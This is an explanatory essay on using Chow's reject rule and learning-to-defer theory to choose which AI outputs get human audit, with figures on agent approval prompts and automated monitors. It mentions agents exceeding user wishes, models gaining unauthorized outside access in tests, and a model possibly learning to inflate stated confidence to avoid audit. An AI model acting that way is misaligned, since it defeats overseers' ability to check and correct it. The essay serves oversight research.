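# Whether Chow's Rule Justifies Sending an AI System's Uncertain Outputs to Human Audit

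## Human audit of AI outputs and the idea of a reject option

In a human audit of an AI system, a person checks a selection of its outputs. An output may be a text, such as an answer or a translation, or an action, such as when a language model running as an agent edits a file, executes a command or sends a message. People can check only a small part of these outputs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for software at OpenAI, where the volume of code that AI systems write soon exceeds what people can review thoroughly. Someone therefore has to choose which outputs people check, and a common proposal is to choose those in which the system has the least confidence. Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 and 1970 for machines that recognise characters, is a precise version of this proposal from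 statistical decision theory.

### How companies choose what people check

Agents' actions are usually selected for human review by type. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default requests the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. OpenAI's Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, but needs approval for steps that lead outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists such steps: network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits to files outside the permitted folders, and visits to a new website. This kind of rule treats all network requests alike, however likely each is to be a mistake.

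Approval requests use up attention quickly. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many also switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by the 750th session.

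Both companies have responded by placing a second model between the agent and the person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to a separate reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the working agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Across OpenAI's internal use, automatic review cuts the number of times agents stop for a person by a factor of about 200, though the ratio depends on the task and the settings.

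Anthropic's version also sorts by type first. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, pass automatically, and a classifier (a model that assigns cases to categories) judges the riskier ones. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries something else, and the system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

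There are too many conversations for people to approve each one, so companies use automatic flags. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude receives a short instruction after each of its responses to assess the conversation for misuse. The assessment includes a priority score for human review. With the model Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human reviewers. At that false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would yield 10,000 false flags, so reviewers would have to rely heavily on the priority score to choose which conversations to read.

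The remaining method is sampling. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, summarises the rates. Automatic monitors check all traffic in some categories and as little as 0.02% in others. A further stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 trajectories (records of individual agent runs) go to researchers for manual review each week.

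### Audit before release and after it

An approval request lets a person audit an output before it is released and takes effect, so the audit can stop an error. An auditor who samples transcripts after release can only repair the damage or measure how often the system errs.

Auditing an action before it happens causes delay, and for most actions the delay may bring little benefit. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers of its public interface. Only 0.8% were judged irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are rough, because they rely on Claude's classifications and, for privacy reasons, nobody could inspect the underlying data by hand. Claude Code's auto mode already relies on the distinction between reversible and irreversible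 actions. It lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a prior check, because the programmer can review the edits later using version control, software that stores every earlier state of the files.

An audit after release can also come very late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. One incident dated from January 2026, but the company did not find the transcripts of it until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed these rather than staff. The search found no other case as severe. By then the company could inform the affected parties and estimate how common such incidents were, but it could no longer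 prevent them.

### The reject option

In most of these arrangements, a fixed rule or a separate monitor selects the cases. The system that does the work can also select them, by declining to decide and passing them on. Claude Code does something like this when it stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that it stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. The company takes this as a sign that the model has some measure of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

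A classifier's option to give no answer is called a reject option, and it goes back to a paper on character recognition that Chow published in December 1957. A machine that has to name every character it scans must guess at the illegible ones. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate Chow's result and explain that forcing decisions on certain observations can make the overall probability of error large, so it is better to let the machine make no decision on them. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a case when its error probability is above a level that depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then examined how the error rate falls as the system rejects more characters.

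Two features of this theory matter for human audit. First, it treats a rejection only as a penalty, ignoring who reads the rejected character afterwards and how well. Second, it assumes that the error probability is known, meaning the true probability that a given output is wrong, given everything known about the input. Hellman and Raviv explicitly assume that the frequency of each class and the distribution of observations within it are known. Nobody knows these things for a language model answering arbitrary questions, so an audit has to rely on a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the output is to be correct.

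### Where a confidence score comes from

Language models offer several such numbers, and they can disagree. The most direct one comes from the way a model produces text. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

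$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.684. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, which here gives about 0.88. Both numbers measure the probability of the exact wording, so a model that is certain of a date but divides its probability between "12 May" and "May 12" will give each version a middling score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that even on multiple-choice questions the result depends on decisions such as which tokens count as the answer.

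A simpler way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works on almost any task, and a user who sees only the text can read the figure. For models trained to follow instructions, the stated figure sometimes matches their accuracy better than the token probabilities do. But it changes with the phrasing of the request, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it conflates whether the model has internal information about its uncertainty with whether it puts that information accurately into words.

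A deployer can also score an output by asking the model the same question several times, say ten, grouping the answers by meaning rather than wording, and taking the largest group's share of the total. If seven of the ten agree, the score is 70%. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

Finally, a separate model can predict the first model's errors. Machine translation has long had such models, called quality estimation models, which predict how good a translation is without comparing it to a correct version.

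### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are correct, so that 90% of the outputs scored 90% are correct. It ranks outputs well if wrong ones tend to score lower than correct ones. The invented figures below, for 400 outputs, show a score that ranks well but is badly calibrated.

| Confidence score | Outputs | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
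| 97% | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 93% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Groups with lower scores contain more errors, so the scores rank the groups correctly, but their values are far off. The lowest score implies 7 errors in its group, which actually contained 50.

Researchers measure calibration and ranking separately. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a group's score and its share of correct outputs, weighted by group size. In the table the gaps are 4, 12, 25 and 43 percentage points, which average 21. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; here it is 0.75. If the deployer replaced the four scores with 95%, 85%, 70% and 50%, the calibration error would drop to zero, but the AUROC would stay at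 0.75 because the order would not change.

Conversely, scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which outputs to audit. Since 300 of the 400 outputs are correct, this would happen if every output got a score of 75%.

A deployer who can make exactly 100 checks and wants to catch as many errors as possible needs only a good ranking of the outputs, which AUROC measures, and the score in the table identifies the worst group. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it doesn't show whether the scores themselves are meaningful, but that judgment is too broad for audits. Calibration becomes important when the deployer has to decide from the score itself whether an output is worth the cost of a check.

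Developers seldom publish either property in a form that deployers could use to decide. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Deployers can measure calibration on their own outputs if they have a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each. The verdict is easy to reach for a multiple-choice answer or for code that must pass a test. It is much harder for a ten-page memo with two false sentences, because someone must first decide what counts as an error.

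### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of outputs that go through without an audit, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. In the table, auditing the 100 outputs with the lowest scores leaves a coverage of 75%, and 50 of the 300 unaudited outputs are wrong, a selective risk of about 17%. Auditing the lowest 200 reduces coverage to 50% and selective risk to 10%. If the deployer had picked the outputs to audit at random, selective risk would have stayed at about 25% in both cases, so the reduction comes entirely from ranking the outputs by score.

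The older literature often reports a slightly different quantity. Hellman and Raviv count the errors that get through as a share of all cases, including rejected ones. With 100 audits, that would be 50 in 400, or 12.5%. This is lower than the selective risk because the denominator includes the audited outputs, which the system didn't have to get right.

Coverage is easier to measure in a deployment than selective risk. In OpenAI's snapshot, three actions in 10,000 reached a person, so coverage was 99.97% if only human audit counts as rejection. We can't tell how many of the other 9,997 were mistakes unless somebody checks a share of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of a set of constructed cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Converting this catch rate into a selective risk would require knowing how common such actions are in real use.

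There are three main views on how a deployer should allocate a limited number of audits. The first, following Chow, is to audit the outputs in which the model has the least confidence. The second is to audit the outputs that an auditor would improve most, which may be different ones because a question that is too hard for the model may also be too hard for the auditor. The third is to reserve some audits for randomly chosen outputs, so that auditors also have a chance of finding errors the model makes with high confidence.

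## The case for a confidence threshold

Auditing an output that is almost certainly correct will almost certainly change nothing, yet it can take as much of the auditor's time as any other audit. This is the intuition behind auditing the least confident outputs. Chow's rule turns this intuition into a cutoff, and if the rule's assumptions hold, no other way of choosing audits does better with the same information.

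In an invented example, a company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day. The company can sort the outputs into four groups, and it knows how often the system errs in each. An error that reaches a customer costs $100. Auditing an output before release costs $5, and the auditor finds and corrects every error.

| Group | Outputs a day | Error probability | Expected errors | Expected loss that one audit prevents (dollars) |
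| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6,000 | 1% | 60 | 1 |
| B | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 4 |
| C | 800 | 15% | 120 | 15 |
| D | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 |

The system makes 400 errors a day, and 220 of them are in groups C and D, which together contain a tenth of the outputs. Group B contains more errors than group D, but auditors would have to read 25 outputs in B to find one error. That would cost $125, which is more than the error itself costs. In D, they would find an error in every second output, at $10 per error.

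### Chow's rule from expected costs

Suppose the deployer releases an output without an audit. The expected cost is then the error probability $p$ multiplied by the cost of an error, $c_E$. With an audit, the cost is the price of the audit, $c_R$, whichever output it is (the R stands for rejection). An audit is therefore cheaper exactly when

$$p\,c_E > c_R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c_R}{c_E}.$$

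This is Chow's rule. To see that no other policy can beat it, let $a_i$ be the probability with which some policy audits output $i$. It is 0 or 1 if the policy is definite about that output, and something in between if it leaves the choice to chance. The total expected cost is a sum with one term for each output, and

$$\sum_i \left[a_i c_R + (1-a_i)\,p_i c_E\right] \;\ge\; \sum_i \min\left(c_R,\; p_i c_E\right).$$

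Each term on the left is a weighted average of two costs, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of them. Chow's rule always chooses the option with the smaller cost, so its cost equals the right-hand side. This short argument covers every possible policy because the decision about one output does not affect the cost of another.

In the example the cutoff is 5/100, or 5%. Groups C and D lie above it and groups A and B below it.

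| Groups audited | Audits | Errors released | Cost of audits (dollars) | Cost of errors (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 400 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| D | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 |
| C and D | 1,000 | 180 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 23,000 |
| B, C and D | 4,000 | 60 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 26,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Auditing C and D is cheapest, at $23,000. Adding group B would prevent another $12,000 of losses but cost $15,000 in audits. Auditing everything is worse than auditing nothing, even though the auditors in this example never make a mistake.

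Under the supplied costs, the best policy still releases 180 errors a day, more than if the company also audited group B. If releasing those errors seems wrong, an error probably costs more than $100. At $150, the cutoff would fall to about 3.3%, and group B would qualify for audit.

The saving over the best blanket policy is $17,000 a day, and it depends entirely on how unevenly the errors are spread. If each of the 10,000 outputs had an error probability of 4%, the system would still make 400 errors, but no output would reach the cutoff, so the company would audit nothing and lose $40,000. A deployer therefore can't judge from a low error rate alone whether audits are worth paying for.

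### Errors that differ in cost

Chow's original derivation is more general. His 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprints in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, deals with machines that read numerals and symbols in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. It assigns a loss to every combination of a true character and a decision by the machine, because misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. The machine works out the expected loss of each possible decision, with rejection as one of them, and takes the decision with the smallest. If all errors have the same loss $w_m$, all rejections $w_r$ and all correct readings $w_c$, this amounts to rejecting a character when

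$$p > \frac{w_r - w_c}{w_m - w_c}.$$

With no loss for a correct reading, the right-hand side is again the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

Modern treatments keep the general form. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, replace the error probability with the conditional risk, the expected loss from releasing the system's answer to a given input *x*:

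$$r(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, h(x))$$

Here $h(x)$ is the system's answer, $y$ runs over the possible correct answers, and $\ell(y, h(x))$ is the loss from giving that answer when $y$ is correct. The deployer audits when the expected loss $r(x)$ exceeds the price of an audit. If every error has the same loss, $r(x)$ is the error probability times that loss, which gives the simple rule again.

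This matters for agents, whose mistakes range from a typo in a comment to a deleted database. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. The expected loss is $10, so a $5 audit is worthwhile even though the system is 99% likely to be right. Another action may have a 40% chance of causing $10 of damage. Its expected loss is $4, so the company should let it through. Ranking the two actions by confidence would put them in the wrong order. Sorting actions by type, as coding agents do when they ask for approval before leaving a sandbox, can roughly account for severity but ignores probability. Chow's theory multiplies probability by severity, so a pure confidence threshold is right only where errors would do about the same damage.

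### Decisions to pass or block

Sometimes the system's own decision is a yes or a no, as with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, and it can be wrong in both directions. Let $p$ now stand for the probability that the action is harmful. The expected costs of the three choices are:

$$\text{pass: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad\quad \text{block: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad\quad \text{audit: } c_R$$

The cost $c_{FN}$ arises when a harmful action passes (a false negative), and $c_{FP}$ arises when the classifier blocks a harmless one (a false positive). Passing is cheaper than an audit if $p$ is below $c_R/c_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper than an audit if $p$ is above $1 - c_R/c_{FP}$. The deployer should audit between these two thresholds. There is room between them only if the lower one really is lower, which means that

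$$\frac{c_R}{c_{FN}} + \frac{c_R}{c_{FP}} < 1.$$

If the sum is 1 or more, an audit never has the lowest expected loss, so the deployer should pass or block every action without an audit.

Suppose a missed harm costs $100, a false alarm $20 and an audit $5. The thresholds are 0.05 and 0.75, and the sum in the condition is 0.30. An action with a 3% chance of being harmful should pass, at an expected cost of $3. One with a 90% chance should be blocked, at an expected cost of $2. At 40%, passing would cost an expected $40 and blocking $12, so the $5 audit is best.

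Without auditors, the company would switch from passing to blocking at a probability of one in six, where each option costs about $16.67. An audit saves the most at this point, so no audit is worth more than about $16.67. As the price of an audit rises towards that amount, the band shrinks from both ends. At $10 an audit, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.50.

A classifier that assigns an action a one-in-six probability of being harmful is 83% confident that the action is harmless. It is least confident when that probability is 50%, but an audit there is worth less than one at one in six, because it replaces a block with an expected cost of only $10. When the two kinds of error have unequal costs, the best cases to audit are those where passing and blocking both have a high expected cost, which may not be those where the classifier is least confident.

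If the two kinds of error have the same cost, the band is symmetrical around 50% and the confidence ranking is right again. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states Chow's rule for this case. With the cost of an error set to 1 and the cost of a rejection to *c*, the classifier rejects when the probability of a "yes" lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. The paper assumes that *c* is below one half, as the condition above requires when the two error costs are equal.

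Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, shows that a reject band is not always worthwhile. He counts the benefits of correct decisions, which a rejected case forgoes, as well as the costs of errors. He tested the rule on a neural network that scored 768 patients for diabetes, using seven sets of costs in which a rejection always cost 12.5. In four of the seven, rejection was never the best choice. One of these four set the loss at 50 for a missed case and 25 for a false alarm, and the gain at 50 for a correct positive and 25 for a correct negative. Rejecting then beats a negative verdict only if the probability of diabetes is above 50%, and beats a positive verdict only if it is below about 17%, so no patient can meet both conditions.

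When Tortorella quadrupled the penalty for both kinds of error and changed nothing else, the classifier began rejecting cases in a middle band of scores. It rejected about half of the test cases, and the average result per patient improved from −7.2 to −4.0. His model somewhat undervalues rejection because it gives a rejected patient none of the benefit of a correct diagnosis, even if the next test provides one. An auditor who reaches the right answer would recover that benefit, so human audits should be worthwhile in more situations than his figures suggest.

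Tortorella finds both thresholds from the network's ROC curve, which plots the share of sick patients the network identifies against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, for every possible cutoff on its score. The score therefore does not have to be a probability. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects this method to a generalisation of Chow's rule.

### Fixing a cost, an error rate or a number of audits

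So far the deployer has had to put a price on an error. Franc and colleagues point out that this is difficult when errors and rejections come in different units, as they would if an error harmed a patient and a rejection used up a doctor's time. A deployer may find it easier to name the error rate it can tolerate, or the number of audits its staff can carry out. These look like different problems, with different goals:

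| The deployer fixes | and then seeks | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the cost of an audit relative to an error | the lowest total cost | $5 against $100 |
| a maximum selective risk | the highest coverage | at most 2% of unaudited outputs wrong |
| a minimum coverage | the lowest selective risk | at least 90% of outputs unaudited |

In the example, all three lead to the same policy of auditing C and D. That leaves 9,000 outputs unaudited (90% of the total), of which 180 (2%) are wrong. The three numbers in the last column therefore describe the same cutoff.

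Franc and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Whichever quantity the deployer fixes, some optimal policy has the following form, with a cutoff $\alpha$ and a probability $\nu$ for the cases that fall exactly on it:

$$\text{probability of release} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \alpha \\ \nu & \text{if } r(x) = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \alpha \end{cases}$$

Suppose a policy audits an output from group B and releases one from group C. If the company audits the C output and releases the B output instead, the number of audits stays the same, but the expected number of released errors falls by 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. A policy that can be improved by such a swap doesn't have the lowest selective risk for its coverage. When no such swap remains, every audited output is at least as risky as every released one, which is what a cutoff produces.

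The same swap works when the deployer has set a maximum selective risk. The swap lowers the risk below that maximum, so the deployer can raise coverage by releasing more outputs. The best policy is to release outputs in order of risk, safest first, until the average risk of the released outputs reaches the maximum.

In the fixed-risk version, the cutoff on individual outputs is usually higher than the target for the average. To keep selective risk at 2%, the company can release outputs with an error probability of 4%, since the many outputs in group A bring the average down. A manager who mistook the 2% target for the cutoff would audit group B as well, which would raise the number of audits from 1,000 to 4,000 a day and reduce selective risk to 1%, lower than the target requires.

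The probability ν is needed when many outputs share the same risk. If the company aims for a selective risk of 2.5%, auditing D alone leaves it too high, at about 3.1%, and auditing all of C and D makes it lower than necessary. The company can meet the target by auditing D and 440 of the 800 outputs in C. It can't tell the outputs in C apart, so it can choose the 440 at random. If every output has a slightly different risk, hardly any fall exactly on the cutoff, and random selection isn't needed.

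The three versions lead to the same form of policy, but the cutoff can differ. In the cost version, the costs alone determine the cutoff. In the other two, it depends partly on how many outputs there are at each level of risk, and in practice a deployer has to find it from data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues remark that the best policy for a fixed error rate is not necessarily Chow's rule, which is true if "Chow's rule" means a cutoff at the cost ratio.

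Chow's 1957 paper already solves the version with fixed coverage, which minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. The machine rejects a character when the probability of the most likely reading is below a constant, and the designer adjusts the constant until the machine rejects the required share, which is in effect an audit budget. The modern literature suggests a shorter history. In a preprint, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) wrote that they knew of no formal definition of this version, and the published paper credits a 2005 paper by Pietraszek.

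### Why a budget needs only a correct ranking

Suppose the company's auditors can check 500 outputs a day. The company should have them check all 200 outputs in D and 300 from C. They will catch 100 + 45 = 145 errors on average. If the company drew the 500 outputs at random, they would catch about 20.

The 500 best audits reduce the total cost from $40,000 to $28,000. 500 random audits would raise it to $40,500, because each one costs $5 and prevents $4 of losses on average. These figures include only the savings from errors that the auditors correct on the spot.

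To pick the 500 outputs, the company needs to know only how the groups rank by error probability, not the probabilities themselves. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score proper if inputs with lower conditional risk always get lower scores. They show that any proper score can replace the risk in the optimal policy, as long as the cutoff is adjusted to match. Labeling the four groups 1 to 4 in order of risk would work as well as using the true probabilities.

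They also describe two ways to learn such a score from past outputs and the losses that followed. One is to train a model to predict the loss on each output by minimising the squared difference between prediction and loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction is the conditional risk. The other method optimises the ranking directly. For each past error, it counts the outputs with an uncertainty score at least as high, which auditors working down the list would reach no later than the error, and weights that count by the size of the loss. The sum of these weighted counts is small when errors with large losses are near the top. Because a count is hard to minimise, the method trains on a smooth approximation. With unlimited data this also yields a correct ranking, but the scores may not be interpretable as probabilities.

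A cost threshold and a budget cutoff therefore use scores differently. A cost threshold stays at 5% every day, so the number of audits varies. If group D grew to 400 outputs one day and group A shrank by 200, the company would need 1,200 audits instead of 1,000. A budget cutoff moves up or down the ranking to keep the number of audits fixed.

Even a cost threshold does not require exact probabilities everywhere. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that the decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below the cutoff. If an answer must be more than 80% likely to be correct to avoid rejection, the system treats 88% and 96% the same way. Their method trains one yes-or-no classifier for each possible answer to decide whether that answer's probability exceeds the required level. Because the level is above one half, at most one answer can pass if the classifiers are right. If none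 passes, the system rejects the case. In the running example, the company needs to know that C is above 5% and that B is below it, and B is fairly close to 5%.

The weakness of a budget cutoff is that the company can't tell from a ranking whether the budget is the right size. With 500 audits a day, the last one falls in group C, where an audit costs $5 and prevents $15 of losses. The company should therefore hire more auditors, and each further audit will bring a net gain of $10 until it reaches 1,000 a day. The next audit would come from group B and lose a dollar. To calculate these gains and losses, the company needs actual error rates, at least near the cutoff. It can get them by recording how often the last audited outputs on the list turn out to be wrong. It needs the rates when it sets the budget, but not each time it selects an output.

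Hellman and Raviv provide an upper limit on the number of audits for a company that plans to use a cost threshold. They show that the share of rejected cases cannot exceed the error rate without rejection, divided by the cutoff on the error probability. With an error rate of 4% and a cutoff of 5%, the limit is 80% of outputs, or 8,000 audits a day. The true number in the example is 1,000, so the limit is very loose, but the company can calculate it without knowing how the errors are distributed.

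### What the proof assumes

Chow's theory assumes that the error probabilities are known. Tortorella considers them extremely difficult to know fully in practice and concludes that Chow's rule is rarely applicable as it stands. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities are estimated with errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

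Chow found in 1970 that, in an optimal system, the error rate can be calculated from the reject rates at different cutoffs. Under this assumption, the company in the example could count the outputs in each group, multiply by the error probabilities and arrive at 4% without checking any of them. Fukunaga and Kessell, in a 1972 paper that Agrawala also reprints, used this relation to test statistical models on unlabelled samples. When they had to estimate the parameters of the distributions, the error rate they inferred from the rejections was lower than the actual one.

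The proof also assumes that every audit costs the same and is equally likely to correct an error if there is one. In the example, each output costs $5 to check, and the auditor is as reliable in D as in A. But the outputs that are hardest for a system may well take people longest to check, and people may also be worse at correcting them. If auditors could correct only one in five of the errors in D, an audit there would prevent $10 of expected losses, compared with $15 in C, so C should come first even though D has the higher error probability. Decision theory can accommodate such differences, since Chow's 1957 formula lets the cost of a rejection depend on the true character, but a simple confidence cutoff cannot. Learning to defer starts from this difficulty and trains a rule that sends each case to the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right.

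The distribution must also stay the same between the time the deployer sets the rule and the time it applies, though how much must stay the same depends on the version of the rule. A cost threshold remains correct if group C doubles in size, provided its outputs are still wrong 15% of the time. But a cutoff that the company tuned on last month's data to keep selective risk at 2% also depends on group sizes. If group A shrank by half, the same cutoff would release 150 errors among 6,000 outputs, and selective risk would rise to 2.5%, even though no output had become riskier. A budget cutoff keeps the number of audits the same through such changes, but only as long as the ranking still holds.

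Finally, the proof assumes that the scores are fixed. Only the cutoff changes between policies, while the outputs and their error probabilities stay the same. This was a safe assumption for cheques, since the bank's choice of cutoff did not affect the ink on the paper. It is less safe for a language model that states its own confidence, if its developer's training rewards outputs that pass without an audit. The model could then learn to report higher confidence without making fewer mistakes.

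## The case for auditing where the auditor adds most

An audit prevents a loss only if the auditor notices the error and corrects it. When an auditor approves a wrong output, the company pays for the audit and the error still reaches the customer. The second view therefore ranks outputs by how much an audit is likely to improve them, not by the model's uncertainty.

### What an audit is worth

The value of an audit is the expected loss that it prevents, before its own cost. It depends on the error probability $p$, on the share $k$ of errors that auditors correct, and on the share $s$ of correct outputs that they change for the worse:

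$$v = c_E\,\left[\,p\,k - (1-p)\,s\,\right]$$

If auditors correct only 20% of the errors in group D, an audit there is worth $10, as in the previous section. Suppose they correct 90% of the errors in group C and spoil no correct outputs. An audit in C is then worth 0.15 × 0.9 × $100 = $13.50, so auditors should start with C.

| How the company spends 500 audits | Audits in C | Audits in D | Errors corrected | Loss prevented (dollars) |
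| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least confident first | 300 | 200 | 60.5 | 6,050 |
| Most valuable first | 500 | 0 | 67.5 | 6,750 |

The audits cost $2,500 either way, so the better order saves $700 a day.

If the company could buy unlimited audits at $5 each, it should still audit all of C and D under the new correction rates, because an audit in either is worth more than $5. If auditors corrected fewer than 10% of the errors in D, an audit there would be worth less than it costs. The company should then either release the outputs most likely to be wrong without an audit or stop using the system for such questions.

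The second term in the formula matters most where the model is usually right. If auditors corrected 90% of the errors in group A but spoiled 2% of its correct outputs, 1,000 audits would remove 9 errors and create about 20.

### The optimal deferral rule

Most of the research on this view concerns a slightly different arrangement, in which a person answers the question instead of the model. Let $q_M(x)$ be the probability that the model is right on input $x$, and $q_A(x)$ the probability that the answer is right if the case goes to the person. Let $c$ be the cost of an audit divided by the cost of an error. Measured in units of one error, keeping the model's answer has an expected cost of $1 - q_M(x)$, and passing the case on has an expected cost of $1 - q_A(x) + c$. Passing it on is cheaper exactly when

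$$q_A(x) - q_M(x) > c.$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected cost. It also shows that a wrong decision raises the expected cost by the difference between the two sides of the inequality, which is small in borderline cases. In the running example, $c$ is 0.05. An audit raises the share of correct outputs from 85% to 98.5% in group C and from 50% to 60% in group D, so both groups qualify for audit.

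If the person is always right, $q_A(x)$ is 1 and the inequality becomes $1 - q_M(x) > c$, which is Chow's rule. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) likewise treats a reject option as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost. Supporters of the second view therefore accept Chow's proof but dispute that its constant cost describes human auditors.

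The same comparison applies when the budget is fixed. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that, if at most a given share of cases can go to people, the best policy is to subtract the person's expected loss from the model's in each case and pass on the cases where the difference exceeds a cutoff. The swap argument from the previous section explains why, with the difference in loss replacing the error probability. The cutoff is never below zero, so the deployer should leave the rest of the budget unused once the model does at least as well as the person on every remaining case.

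This rule measures the person's loss by averaging the losses of individual people, which can differ from the loss of their average answer. Suppose the correct figure is 10 and two experts estimate 8 and 12. Their average is right, but whichever expert gets the case will be off by 2. Okati and colleagues prove that using the average answer gives a biased estimate of the loss when experts disagree.

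An early test of the idea used photographs of the retina that both doctors and an image classifier had graded for diabetic eye disease. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports an error rate of about 5.5% for doctors and 4% for the classifier. When the classifier graded the images on which it had the larger advantage and doctors graded the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Doctors had a lower error probability than the classifier on only about 5% of the images. Part of the improvement came from second opinions, which doctors could give on their remaining images because they no longer had to grade every one. The 3.5% figure therefore reflects both better selection and more effort per case.

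### Learning the rule from past decisions

A deployer has to estimate this rule from past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this by adding a score for "defer" to the scores a classifier computes for its $K$ possible answers. The system passes the case to the person if "defer" has the highest score, and otherwise gives the highest-scoring answer.

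Training should minimise the number of mistakes that the system and the person make together. Mozannar and Sontag minimise a smooth substitute for that number, called a surrogate loss. Let $s_j$ be option $j$'s share after the usual conversion of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the correct answer is $y$ and the person answered $a$, the loss is

$$L = -\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[a = y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}.$$

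The first term rewards a high share for the correct answer. The second applies only if the person was right, and rewards a high share for deferral. Averaged over many cases with the same input, the loss is lowest when

$$s_y = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 + q_A(x)}, \qquad s_{\text{defer}} = \frac{q_A(x)}{1 + q_A(x)}.$$

Both fractions have the same denominator, so deferral has the highest share exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the person is right 75% of the time. The answers then get shares of about 34%, 17% and 6%, and deferral gets 43%, so the system defers. This property makes the surrogate loss consistent, meaning that minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model leads to the optimal rule. The formula has no penalty for asking the person, but Mozannar and Sontag's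 more general version can include one.

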